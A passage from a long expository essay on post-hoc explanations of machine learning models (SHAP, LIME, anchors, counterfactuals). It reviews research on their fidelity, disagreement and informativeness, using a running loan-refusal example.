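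Even an artificial reference is a choice that affects the SHAP explanation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a linear model that uses height, weight and gender, with zero as the reference value for every feature. If men are coded as 0, SHAP attributes no effect to being male in a man's prediction. If they are coded as 1, it attributes an effect of −10, although the two models give identical predictions for everyone. Using the average person as the reference solves this problem for linear models, but that person is half male and half female.

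### Marginal and conditional SHAP

When the reference data contain many people, there is also a choice about whose values to use. Suppose only the applicant's income, 30, is given to the model. The marginal approach fills in debts from everyone in the data, whatever they earn. The conditional approach uses only debts typical of people who earn 30. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional approach, but approximated it with the marginal one because it is easier to calculate.

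Merrick and Taly show how much the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP can matter, using a model that recommends movers for a removal company. The model recommends every man and no woman, regardless of how well they lift. In the data, 90% of the applicants are men, and all the good lifters are men. For a man who lifts well, the score is 0.1 above the average. Marginal SHAP assigns the whole 0.1 to being male. Conditional SHAP assigns 0.05 to being male and 0.05 to lifting well. It credits lifting, which the model never uses, because knowing that someone lifts well reveals that he is a man.

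Now suppose the model recommends good lifters and ignores sex. With the same data, marginal SHAP gives sex a share of zero, although everyone the model recommends is a man. Conditional SHAP gives it a small share, about 0.03, because lifting and sex are statistically linked. Someone investigating discrimination may want to know about that link.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the marginal version on causal grounds. They distinguish a person's real characteristics from the numbers entered into the computer. To learn what an input does, they argue, one should set it to a value and let the other inputs vary as they usually do, as the marginal approach does. This does not require knowing how income affects debt in the real world, because the only causal relationship at issue is between the model's inputs and its output.

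The main objection to the marginal version is that, like LIME's default sampling for tables, it creates combinations of features that few real people have. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the conditional version, on the grounds that the alternatives give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistical structure of the data. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard. Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for studying the model's functional form and conditional values for studying the information it depends on.

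Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues point out that hardly anyone in a data set will be exactly 5.879 feet tall, so analysts have to average over people of similar height, which requires defining "similar", or train another model to fill the gaps. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds conditional attributions highly sensitive to sparse data. For an applicant who wants to know what the lender's model did with their data, the marginal version seems better, since it never attributes a decision to a feature that the model ignores. Someone looking for proxies would probably want both. A lender that says only that it uses SHAP hasn't specified which version it computes.

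### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, tried to fix a problem with their own earlier method, which is that a LIME explanation doesn't show which other cases it applies to. An anchor is an if-then rule that is true of the query and nearly guarantees the model's output, whatever happens to the other features. It has two measures of quality:

- Precision is the share of altered cases satisfying the rule that get the same output as the query.
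- Coverage is the share of all altered cases that satisfy the rule.

The aim is to find the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is, with high probability, at least *τ*. Ribeiro and colleagues set *τ* to 0.95. Checking every possible rule would take too long, so the basic algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. At each step, it runs the model on more altered cases for the most promising candidates until there is enough evidence to pick the most precise one. It stops when a rule passes the threshold. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default software looks for short rules instead of measuring coverage, since short rules tend to cover more cases.

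For the loan applicant, "income below 40 and debt above 5" is an anchor for refusal with a precision of 1. Unlike the SHAP values, this precision doesn't depend on the other people in the data, because the model refuses everyone who satisfies the rule. But the search might choose a shorter rule instead. Suppose 96% of the altered cases with a debt above 5 have an income below 40. "Debt above 5" then has a precision of 0.96, which passes the threshold, and it covers more cases. The applicant would receive a rule that doesn't mention income, even though earning 40 would be enough for approval.

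An anchor's cut-offs may not match the model's either. "Income below 35 and debt above 6" also has a precision of 1 and would be a valid anchor if the software tested only those values, though it would cover fewer people. The applicant therefore can't treat the numbers in an anchor as targets.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on models of 400 boosted trees. In one model, which used Lending Club data, a credit score of 649 or less was enough on its own for the model to predict a bad loan. In another, which predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, one anchor for "re-arrested" was being male, black and unmarried, with one to five prior offences and a crime not against property. They concluded that this model would be unfair if courts used it for bail decisions. They also warned that cases near the border between two outcomes may need longer rules, and that these may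 be the cases in which people most want an explanation.

Anchors improve on LIME by making their limits explicit. If another applicant owes 4, the rule doesn't apply and gives no information about that person. In Ribeiro and colleagues' user study, people predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more accurately and with less effort using anchors than using linear explanations.

### Counterfactuals

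An anchor describes conditions that are enough to keep the refusal in place, while a counterfactual describes a change that would reverse it. The applicant's two routes to approval, a debt of 5 or an income of 40, are counterfactuals.

Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals by turning the training of a model around. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model until its outputs are right. Here the model stays fixed and the search adjusts the data until the output is the desired one:

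find the *x*′ that minimises *λ* × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

- *x* is the query, *x*′ is the changed version, and *y*′ is the desired output.
- The first term is the penalty for missing the desired output. The search keeps increasing *λ* until *x*′ comes close enough to it.
- *d* is the distance between the changed version and the query, which keeps the change small.

Wachter and colleagues solved this with an optimiser that follows the model's gradients, so their implementation needs access to more than the model's inputs and outputs. It would also fail on the example lender's model, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Trying out changed inputs instead works for such a model and makes the method model-agnostic.

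*Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* recommends measuring how far a counterfactual is from the original case by adding up the absolute changes in all features. Each change is first divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature typically varies in the data. Minimising this distance favours counterfactuals that change few features, which are easier to explain to people.

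Their experiment with law school data shows how much the choice of distance matters. A small neural network predicted students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and each counterfactual described inputs that would have produced an average prediction. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39, an ordinary squared distance gave a grade average of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. The recommended distance gave an exam score of 34 and left the grade average unchanged. The ordinary distance favoured changes to grades because grades have a much smaller numerical range than exam scores. For two other students, it produced impossible grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4.

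Wachter and colleagues often prefer to give people several different counterfactuals instead of only the closest one. But according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), most research has stuck to one type, the closest input with a different outcome.

### From changed features to possible actions

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, argue that the distance between a person's data and a counterfactual has little to do with how hard the change is for that person. One lender's data might make a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of income, while a competitor's data might make it equivalent to $10,000. The two could then give the same applicant different advice for purely statistical reasons. A better scale would measure how much money, time or effort a change takes, but this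 varies from person to person, and lenders don't know it. Collecting enough information about people's lives to estimate it would seriously invade their privacy.

A single action can also change several features. A person can earn more by changing jobs, which resets their length of employment, or by waiting for a raise, which lengthens it. If the model uses both features, a new job with the advised increase in income may not be enough for approval, while a raise smaller than that increase may be enough.

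A counterfactual doesn't tell people what they must leave unchanged, either. Suppose the example applicant follows the advice to reduce their debt to 5, but does so by selling a van they use for work, and their income falls to 24. The lender's model would refuse them again, because a debt of 5 is only enough with an income of at least 25.

Wachter and colleagues knowingly treat features as independent. They argue that building an accurate causal model is extremely difficult, and that independence is a sensible assumption when someone is checking their file for mistakes, since an error in one entry needn't affect another. This argument justifies the assumption well for checking data, but less well for giving advice.

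Barocas and colleagues add that more of a feature isn't always better. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so an applicant who stays longer than the counterfactual suggests could end up worse off. Many lenders also set an interest rate when they approve a loan. A counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan may be useless to someone who wants a cheap one, and the lender chooses which outcome the counterfactual leads to.

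A counterfactual found by searching for the easiest change may leave out the most important reason for a decision. If the decision depended largely on something the applicant can't alter, the counterfactual could hide this and make the outcome seem to have been under their control.

### Why the attributions differ

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general account of why attribution methods disagree. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear formula to the decision model around the query. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which determines what the formula has to match. Five of them illustrate the pattern:

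| Method | How it alters the query | What the formula has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Switches features off, with more weight on close cases | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Tests one feature at a time | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise to all features | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales all features between zero and their actual values | Gradients |

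This is true of LIME and Kernel SHAP mostly by definition, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, because both were already regressions. The result is more surprising for the gradient methods, which other researchers developed from quite different ideas.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let *d* be the smallest worst-case error that any linear formula can achieve over all possible inputs. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least *d*. If the decision model is linear, *d* is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. For any other model, no explanation is best unless a neighbourhood is specified.

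The loan example shows this on a small scale. When the reference is someone who earns 28 and owes 3, the SHAP formula starts at 1 (approval) and subtracts 1 if the debt is 8. It matches the model for all four combinations of the two people's incomes and debts. But for someone who earns 45 and owes 8, the formula predicts a refusal, while the model approves the loan.

Han and colleagues then tested the methods on a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features. For 100 predictions, they changed the features that each method ranked least important and measured how much the output moved. When they replaced these features with zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion and Integrated Gradients did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. Each group did best on the test that resembled its own neighbourhood, so a lender that chooses the test can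 largely determine which method appears most accurate.

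## In what sense is an explanation a model of a model?

If no linear formula fits a decision model everywhere, an explanation based on a linear formula can be accurate only within limits. Scientists often use models with such limits. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) compares local surrogates to Newtonian physics, which works for most everyday engineering but is inaccurate at very large and very small scales. GPS satellites, for example, aren't accurate enough unless their designers allow for general relativity.

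Engineers can rely on Newton's laws because they know where the laws fail. Surrogates can be just as useful to experts who know where the surrogates are accurate, where they fail and where nobody has tested them. But a surrogate can mislead a lay person who takes it to describe how the decision model works. In the loan example, the surrogate for the narrow neighbourhood gave income no weight, which is right for incomes of 30 and 35 but wrong for the same applicant with an income of 42.

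Mittelstadt and colleagues contrast such models with the explanations people give each other. They draw on a review by Tim Miller, who found that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two causes, and can ask follow-up questions. A refused applicant wants to know why the lender didn't approve the loan, but would have to work that out from a list of coefficients.

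Mittelstadt and colleagues think counterfactuals are better than surrogate models. A lender can compute a counterfactual directly from the decision model, so no one has to check a surrogate's accuracy. The main risk is that the counterfactual is irrelevant to the person who receives it. The same three researchers proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, so they weren't neutral, but they are right about accuracy.

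*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) points out that a counterfactual is not quite a contrastive explanation. The contrastive question "Why did the lender refuse me instead of approving me?" is about the actual decision, and the answer is that the applicant's income was below 40 and their debt above 5. The counterfactual question "What would have got me approved?" has a hypothetical answer, such as a debt of 5. An applicant who gets only the hypothetical answer may never learn that income mattered too.

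### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018) writes in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations "must be wrong." An explanation completely faithful to what the decision model computes would equal that model, and the lender could use the explanation instead. Any explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, someone who can't tell which cases are in the 10% it gets wrong has no reason to trust it.

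Agreement of 90% with the decision model would be a good result. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) cites tests in which the best method only approached 85%, and LIME often scored lower.

Rudin's argument holds against a surrogate that has to represent the whole model. Suppose the lender used hundreds of decision trees that always gave the same answers as its simple two-condition rule. The rule would then explain the trees perfectly, and the lender would not need them.

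But an explanation can be simpler because it covers less. "The model refuses everyone with an income below 40 and a debt above 5" has no exceptions, but it doesn't cover everyone else. "The model would approve this applicant at a debt of 5" is also true. Rudin's argument shows only that such statements can't replace the model, not that they are wrong. Whether they are true is a separate question from how much they reveal about other applicants.

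### Idealisation

Philosophers of science reply more directly that a false model can still help people understand something. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) addresses the charge that methods such as LIME produce mere rationalisations, because the surrogate calculates differently from the decision model and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both facts but denies that people therefore learn little from a surrogate.

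Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It treats molecules as if they never interacted, which is false of every real gas. Such a deliberate falsehood is called an idealisation. Physicists have a more accurate equation, yet someone who learns the simple law still gains some understanding of gases. The idealisation makes the model simple enough to grasp, and setting the interactions to zero also shows that they hardly matter under ordinary conditions. Fleisher argues that a LIME coefficient of zero does the same for an unimportant feature.

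Some idealisations go further and leave out things that do matter. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food by modelling an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Real bat populations are finite and reproduce sexually, but the model isolates the long-run benefit of returning favours. LIME similarly ignores large changes to the query to focus on small ones, which Fleisher thinks are more useful to a loan applicant.

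Páez disagrees with Mittelstadt and colleagues, and thinks the resemblance to scientific models counts in favour of surrogates. A subway map distorts distances and the routes of tunnels, but passengers can use it as long as the lines, stations and intersections are right. Páez requires surrogates to be as faithful as possible, with their limits fully disclosed. He is less enthusiastic about model-agnostic probing, since changing some inputs and watching the outputs supports only weak generalisations. In his view, understanding a decision requires some understanding of the model behind it.

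To tell good idealisations from bad ones, Sullivan contrasts the gas law, which distorts only what makes no difference to the result, with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This distortion changed the result by putting too much of the blame on farms, and the limit was later dropped.

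Sullivan suggests testing explanations in a similar way, by removing every feature the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking whether the decision stays the same. She knew of no experiment that had done this, but concluded from other evidence that LIME and SHAP probably distort things that matter.

We can apply the test to the loan example by keeping the debt at 8 and varying the income, which the narrow surrogate treats as irrelevant. The loan is refused at every income below 40 and approved at 40. The explanation is therefore a good idealisation for an applicant whose income will stay near 30, but a bad one for an applicant who has just been offered a job that pays 42. The second applicant might spend their savings on reducing the debt when the new salary alone would have been enough for approval.

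A physicist can measure the pressure of a gas to judge whether the simple law applies, but the applicant can't make a similar check by running the lender's model at other incomes. Sullivan similarly argues that the gas law succeeds mainly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealises, while many people who receive explanations of AI decisions have no comparable knowledge. Fleisher also concedes that when a lender owes an applicant the reasons for a refusal, those reasons have to be true. So his defence shows that surrogates can provide understanding, but not that they do so for a particular applicant.

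Stating the limits of an explanation would help a lot. "Only your debt matters" is false, but it becomes true if the lender adds "for incomes between 30 and 35". Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend telling people which range of cases an approximation covers and why the explainer chose it. This is easy with two features but much harder with several hundred, and the applicant would still have to trust the lender about where the limits are.

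### Behaviour, computation and the world

Some of this disagreement arises because an explanation can describe any of three things. The first is the model's input-output behaviour, meaning which decisions it gives for which inputs. The second is the internal computation that produces those decisions. The third is the world that the model makes predictions about, such as which borrowers repay and why.

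Rudin illustrates the difference between the first two with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. But because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, a formula that includes race could predict the scores quite well even if COMPAS never used race. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

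Changing one input at a time gives better evidence about which inputs a model uses than fitting a formula to real people's scores, but it still can't reveal how the model computes its answer. If hundreds of decision trees and a two-condition rule give the same answer for every possible input, outside testing can't tell them apart. The difference probably matters little to a refused applicant, since either system would treat them identically, but it matters much more to an engineer who has to repair the model.

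Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, describe a chain from the world to a model to the model's explanation. We can check whether the model's predictions match what happens and whether the explanation matches the model, but even perfect matches would not tell us whether the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes.

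For example, a model might predict defaults perfectly from debt, and an explanation might correctly identify debt as the basis for the predictions, even though unstable work causes both the debts and the defaults. Oh and Jin write about science, where they think explanations can suggest hypotheses if outside evidence supports them. They use Fleisher's phrase "model of a model" to make clear that the explanation is one step further from the world than the model is.

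The same gap exists in lending. "Your debt counted against you" describes the model but doesn't establish that debt makes borrowers likely to default, so a lender that wants to justify its debt limit needs evidence about borrowers. Advice on recourse also depends on the world, as Sullivan notes, so an explanation can describe the model correctly and still be poor advice.

### True to the model or true to the data

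The choice between marginal and conditional SHAP is partly a choice between these targets. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is better in general. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index (BMI). As in the removal company example, marginal SHAP gave the unused feature a share of zero, which is true to the model, while conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit, which is true to the data.

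They then considered a bank explaining loan refusals. Using Lending Club data, they trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set as many as ten features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking.

This result was almost guaranteed. For a linear model, the marginal SHAP value of feature *i* is:

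*φ*ᵢ = *β*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ)

Here *β*ᵢ is the feature's coefficient, *x*ᵢ is the applicant's value and *μ*ᵢ is the average. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds of default, which is the score the experiment measured, so the expression is exactly how much the score changes when the feature moves to its average. The marginal ranking therefore puts the most effective changes first by definition. The experiment also treated every feature as changeable, although the data included applicants' ages.

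Conditional SHAP did better when the goal was to learn about the world rather than the model. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, plus random noise. They fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick only some genes from a correlated group and can miss ones that matter. Conditional SHAP spread the credit over correlated genes and identified more of the 40 that affected the response.

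They could check this only because they had created the drug response themselves. Lenders have no list of the true causes of default. A high conditional SHAP value is a reason to investigate a feature but doesn't show that the feature causes default.

### Does SHAP approximate anything?

Whether an explanation approximates the decision model matters in a dispute. Leonelli (2026) objects in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that a person who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation, built by a different system, and not the model itself. Suppose our applicant receives LIME's formula for the wider neighbourhood, which predicts 0.25 for an application for which the model's output is 0. They can prove that the formula is wrong, but the lender can agree and still refuse the loan, because it didn't use the formula to make the decision.

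Leonelli goes too far, though, in claiming that such explanations have no formal relationship to the model. Garreau and von Luxburg derived such a relationship for LIME applied to linear models, and SHAP values must add up to the difference between two of the model's outputs. An explanation can also help an applicant challenge the decision itself, for instance by pointing to a wrong debt figure in the lender's file, in which case the dispute is about the data rather than the approximation.

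Some software vendors deny that their explanations approximate the model. Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025), a white paper from a supplier of credit models to lenders, states that the company's Shapley-based methods are "not based on model approximations". It compares LIME to describing a curve with a series of straight lines. For models made of decision trees, Zest AI uses an algorithm that calculates exact Shapley values. For neural networks, it uses Integrated Gradients, which takes gradients directly from the network. The paper also cites a 2022 study by Stanford University and the research group FinRegLab, which tested Zest AI's technology among others. In that study, the tools that most reliably identified the factors behind refusals all used a version of SHAP.

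Zest AI is right that Shapley values can be calculated exactly, since an algorithm for trees avoids the sampling error of Kernel SHAP. But even exact values don't describe the model exactly. If we compare the applicant with a person who earns 45 and owes 3, the Shapley values are exactly −0.5 for income and −0.5 for debt. Adding only the income value to that person's output of 1 gives 0.5 for someone who earns 30 and owes 3, but the model's actual output for someone with those figures is 1.

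LIME's numbers come from the decision model's outputs too. On the four cases with a new income of 42 and a new debt of 4, LIME and Kernel SHAP gave the same two slopes, so if LIME's slopes approximate the model, Kernel SHAP's seem to as well. *Explaining Explanations in AI* treats both methods as linear approximations that give different weights to the altered cases.

I think both sides are right about different uses of the same number. The −0.5 for income is the exact average of two changes in output, 0 and −1. It is an approximation only when the applicant uses it to predict the effect of a different income, because changing the income either reverses the decision or leaves it unchanged.

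Even an exact value depends on choices that the model doesn't determine. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and provides a ten-item checklist for reporting them. The choice of reference is one of these assumptions, so a lender that reports a SHAP value should also say whom it compared the applicant with.

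## What does one explanation reveal about the rest of the model?

Suppose the lender also has a capped model, which follows the same rule as the original but refuses everyone with an income above 100. Both models refuse our applicant, who has an income of 30 and a debt of 8, and the explanations are the same. With a reference applicant who earns 45 and owes 3, income and debt each have a SHAP value of −0.5 under both models, because the calculation never uses an income above 45. The counterfactuals (a debt of 5 or an income of 40) and the anchor ("income below 40 and debt above 5") are also the same. But someone who earns 120 gets a loan from the original model and a refusal from the capped one.

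All these explanations are accurate, so better fidelity wouldn't help the applicant find out which model the lender uses.

### When an explanation is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what a person can rule out after receiving an explanation. They start with the class of models that the person considers possible, such as all decision trees, and compare two sets:

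- *P*, the models in the class that give the query the same output as the actual model;
- *E*, the models in *P* for which the explanation is also correct.

An explanation is non-trivial if *E* is smaller than *P*, meaning that it rules out at least one model. This is a very weak requirement. For example, a decision tree's gradient is zero except at its steps, so learning that the gradient is zero at the query rules out only the trees with a step at exactly that point. Shifting the step in one of those trees very slightly gives a tree that fits the explanation and treats everyone else in a data set as before.

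Günther and colleagues therefore define a stricter term. Draw a random sample *S* of *n* other cases and list every combination of outputs that the models in *P* could give them. Then make the same list for *E*. The explanation is informative if

probability(the list for *E* is shorter than the list for *P*) > 0

An explanation is uninformative if it rules out no combination of outputs for the other cases that was possible before. For example, "the model refused you because it gave your application a 0" is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing. Even an informative explanation may rule out very little, and the definition doesn't require that anyone can work out what it rules out. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

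The result also depends on what the person already knows. If they know that the model is linear, its output and gradient at one point determine the whole model. But if the model may also have wiggles too small to matter for its predictions, the gradient at the query can take almost any value and becomes uninformative.

### Results for gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The theorems assume tabular data and exactly computed explanations. In the table, a Lipschitz function is one whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate *L*.

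| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its steepness; any polynomial | The gradient has limits on both its size and its rate of change; the polynomial has a limited degree and limited coefficients |
| Marginal SHAP | Any decision tree | The tree has a limited depth |
| Anchor | Any decision tree, for a precision between 0 and 1 | The tree has a limited depth, or the precision is exactly 1 |
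| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | Any decision tree, continuous function or differentiable function | The tree has a limited depth, or the function is Lipschitz and the person also learns the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | – | The model is any of the functions in the row above |

For gradients, a limit on steepness isn't enough, because a score could rise at an income of 30 and start to fall at 30.01. A limit *β* on how fast the gradient changes, which is a limit on curvature, prevents this. It guarantees that for any other case *y*,

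|*f*(*y*) − *f*(*x*) − gradient × (*y* − *x*)| ≤ (*β*/2) × distance²

Suppose a smooth credit score rises by 0.03 per thousand euros at the applicant's income, and *β* is 0.002. An extra 10,000 euros of income then raises the score by between 0.2 and 0.4. An extra 30,000 euros changes it by between 0 and 1.8, so the applicant can't be sure that the score rises at all.

A counterfactual normally reveals the outcome for only one more case, but it reveals more if we know a limit on how fast the model's score can change. Suppose a positive score means approval, the score changes by at most 0.02 per thousand euros, and the counterfactual scores 0.1. The model must then approve every application less than 0.1/0.02 = 5 thousand euros away from the counterfactual.

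The closest counterfactual is informative without any such limit. With debt and income on the same scale, the nearest application that would be approved is 3 units from the applicant's, so the lender would refuse every application closer than that. But Günther and colleagues point out that practical software searches for a nearby counterfactual and doesn't guarantee that it is the nearest.

Anchors have a similar problem. If an anchor's precision is exactly 1, everyone who satisfies its rule gets the same outcome, but at 0.96 any one of them could be an exception. The usual search estimates precision from a finite number of altered cases, so it can't establish that a rule has no exceptions when the model is unknown.

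### Why the proof works for SHAP

The negative result for SHAP is the most surprising, because SHAP uses cases far from the query. To explain our applicant's refusal, marginal SHAP combines their income with other people's debts and their debt with other people's incomes. On a plot of income against debt, these combinations lie on two lines, one where income is 30 and one where debt is 8. The SHAP values depend only on the model's outputs along those lines and on its average output over the whole population.

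We can choose any other model that refuses the applicant, and any finite list of people who are not on those two lines. We can then change the lender's model in a tiny box around each listed person so that it gives the same outputs as the other model there. These changes may alter the average output, so we adjust the outputs in one further region to restore it. The applicant's SHAP values are then the same as under the original model. Since we could have chosen any other model that refuses the applicant, these values don't rule out any outputs for the people on the list.

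For example, if the reference data included people with incomes above 100, the capped model would produce different SHAP values for our applicant. But a more contrived model could refuse all those high earners except the ones who owe exactly 8, and approve an equal share of people with incomes below 25 who don't owe 8. That model would give the applicant the same SHAP values as the original.

Such modifications need a tree with many branches. A tree of depth *K* has at most 2ᴷ endpoints, so a long enough list of people can use them all, leaving none to correct the average. SHAP therefore becomes informative for shallow trees. It is uninformative, however, for generalised additive models whose components are trees of any depth, even though SHAP works unusually well for additive models, where each value is exactly the feature's own contribution minus its average.

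### What if the lender knows more about its model?

Lenders use models from restricted classes rather than arbitrary functions, and their developers know which algorithm they used, how many trees the model has and which constraints they imposed. The theorems allow for such restrictions because they depend on the class of possible models. But that class depends on what the recipient of the explanation knows, and an applicant usually knows none of these facts. To narrow the class for the applicant, the lender would have to disclose the relevant facts along with the explanation.

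One explanation would reveal much more if combined with certain facts about the model. For example, the lender might guarantee that a higher income or a lower debt never turns an approval into a refusal. Common gradient boosting software can impose this constraint. The guarantee rules out the capped model. It also means that if the model approves someone with an income of 40 and a debt of 8, it approves everyone who earns at least 40 and owes at most 8.

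Knowing a limit on the model's size helps less. The original rule and the capped model both fit in a tree with at most three questions per applicant, so explanations are technically informative to someone who knows that limit, but they still can't tell the two models apart. The limit is even less useful for larger models. A sum of 400 trees, each three questions deep, is equivalent to a single tree that may be up to 1,200 questions deep, so the limit excludes very little that would worry an applicant.

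Günther and colleagues also suggest adding to the explanation a guaranteed limit on how fast the gradient can change within a certain distance of the query. They prove that this makes gradients informative even for a class of models where the gradient alone is not. The lender would have to derive the limit from the model's structure, because a finite number of tests can't establish it for an unknown model.

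They conjecture more generally that a model can have useful local explanations for everyone only if it is already simple. "Simple" here can mean that the score changes smoothly, and a neural network with a smooth score may still be far too complicated to read. Local explanations could be useful for such models, so the conjecture does not necessarily support Rudin's view that lenders should use readable models instead.

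### Can many explanations map the model?

Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that one explanation isn't enough to evaluate a whole model, so they created SP-LIME, which selects a small set of representative cases and shows their LIME explanations together. It adds cases one at a time, each time choosing the one whose explanation covers new features with the greatest total importance.

Another common approach is to average the absolute SHAP values of a feature over the whole population:

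aggregate importance of feature *i* = average of |*φ*ᵢ(*x*)| over all cases *x*

According to *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025), practitioners typically discard features when this average is small. But a feature with a small average can still have a large effect on a few people. If one applicant in 200 earns more than 100, the cap barely changes the average for income, but it determines the outcome for nearly all of the applicants who earn more than 100.

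Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, though for anchors they assume that the rules don't overlap. A flexible enough model can match each explanation within a small region and still give any outputs elsewhere.

This result is less damaging than it sounds, because it covers only what someone can rule out with certainty. By that standard, even a million of the model's actual decisions would reveal nothing about the next applicant, since a deep enough tree could fit them all and still give that applicant any output. Random sampling supports weaker but useful conclusions. If someone writes down a summary of the model and then finds that it matches the model's output for all of 1,000 randomly drawn applicants, they can be 95% confident that the summary is wrong for fewer than 0.3% of applicants, however complicated the model is. Günther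 and colleagues leave this kind of probabilistic reasoning to future research.

Explaining a large random sample of cases can therefore probably give a good picture of how a model treats most people, but it is much less reliable for finding a rule that affects one applicant in 10,000. SP-LIME doesn't select cases at random, so the 0.3% calculation doesn't apply to them, though they may be better for spotting unusual features.

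### Questions that SHAP values can't answer

An applicant who sees a negative SHAP value for income will probably conclude that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, show that this conclusion can be no better than a guess. They study how the model's output responds when one feature changes by up to a set amount while the others stay fixed. For recourse, they ask whether raising the feature gives a better output than lowering it. For a spurious feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, they ask whether the output changes at all.

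The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness, another name for the efficiency axiom, requires the attributions to sum to the model's output minus its average output on the reference data. Linearity requires that when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the same attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

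With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to be *f*(*x*) minus the average of *f*. This number doesn't depend on whether *f* is rising, falling or flat at *x*. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that adding more features doesn't solve this problem. For any attribution value and any behaviour near the query, some model has both, because its outputs further away can be chosen to produce that value. The proof requires the possible models to include certain functions made of straight pieces, which moderately complex neural networks can represent.

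Suppose someone uses an attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, *A* and *B*. Let *a* be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models that behave like *A* near the query, and *b* the lowest among those that behave like *B*. The theorem is then

*a* + *b* ≤ 1

A coin toss achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee doing better than chance. The "no free lunch" theorem of Han and colleagues implied that an explanation must fail in some neighbourhood, but this limit applies to the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

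In the loan example, the capped model approves someone who earns 95 and owes 3. Compared with our refused applicant, they get +0.5 for income and +0.5 for debt. If they took the positive value for income as advice to earn more and raised their income to 105, the model would refuse them.

A Shapley value near zero doesn't necessarily show that a feature has no effect, but researchers have read it that way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues interpreted values near zero as showing that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

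The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might work better on trained models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables (one about credit approval) and three of images. For 20 cases per data set, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the real changes in output with those inferred from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were fairly simple, which would fit the conjecture of Günther and colleagues.

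The experiments used neural networks rather than the boosted trees common in finance, so the ranking of methods may not carry over. Failing these tests is also not exactly a fault of SHAP, because a SHAP value isn't a forecast of what a change would do.

### Testing the change directly

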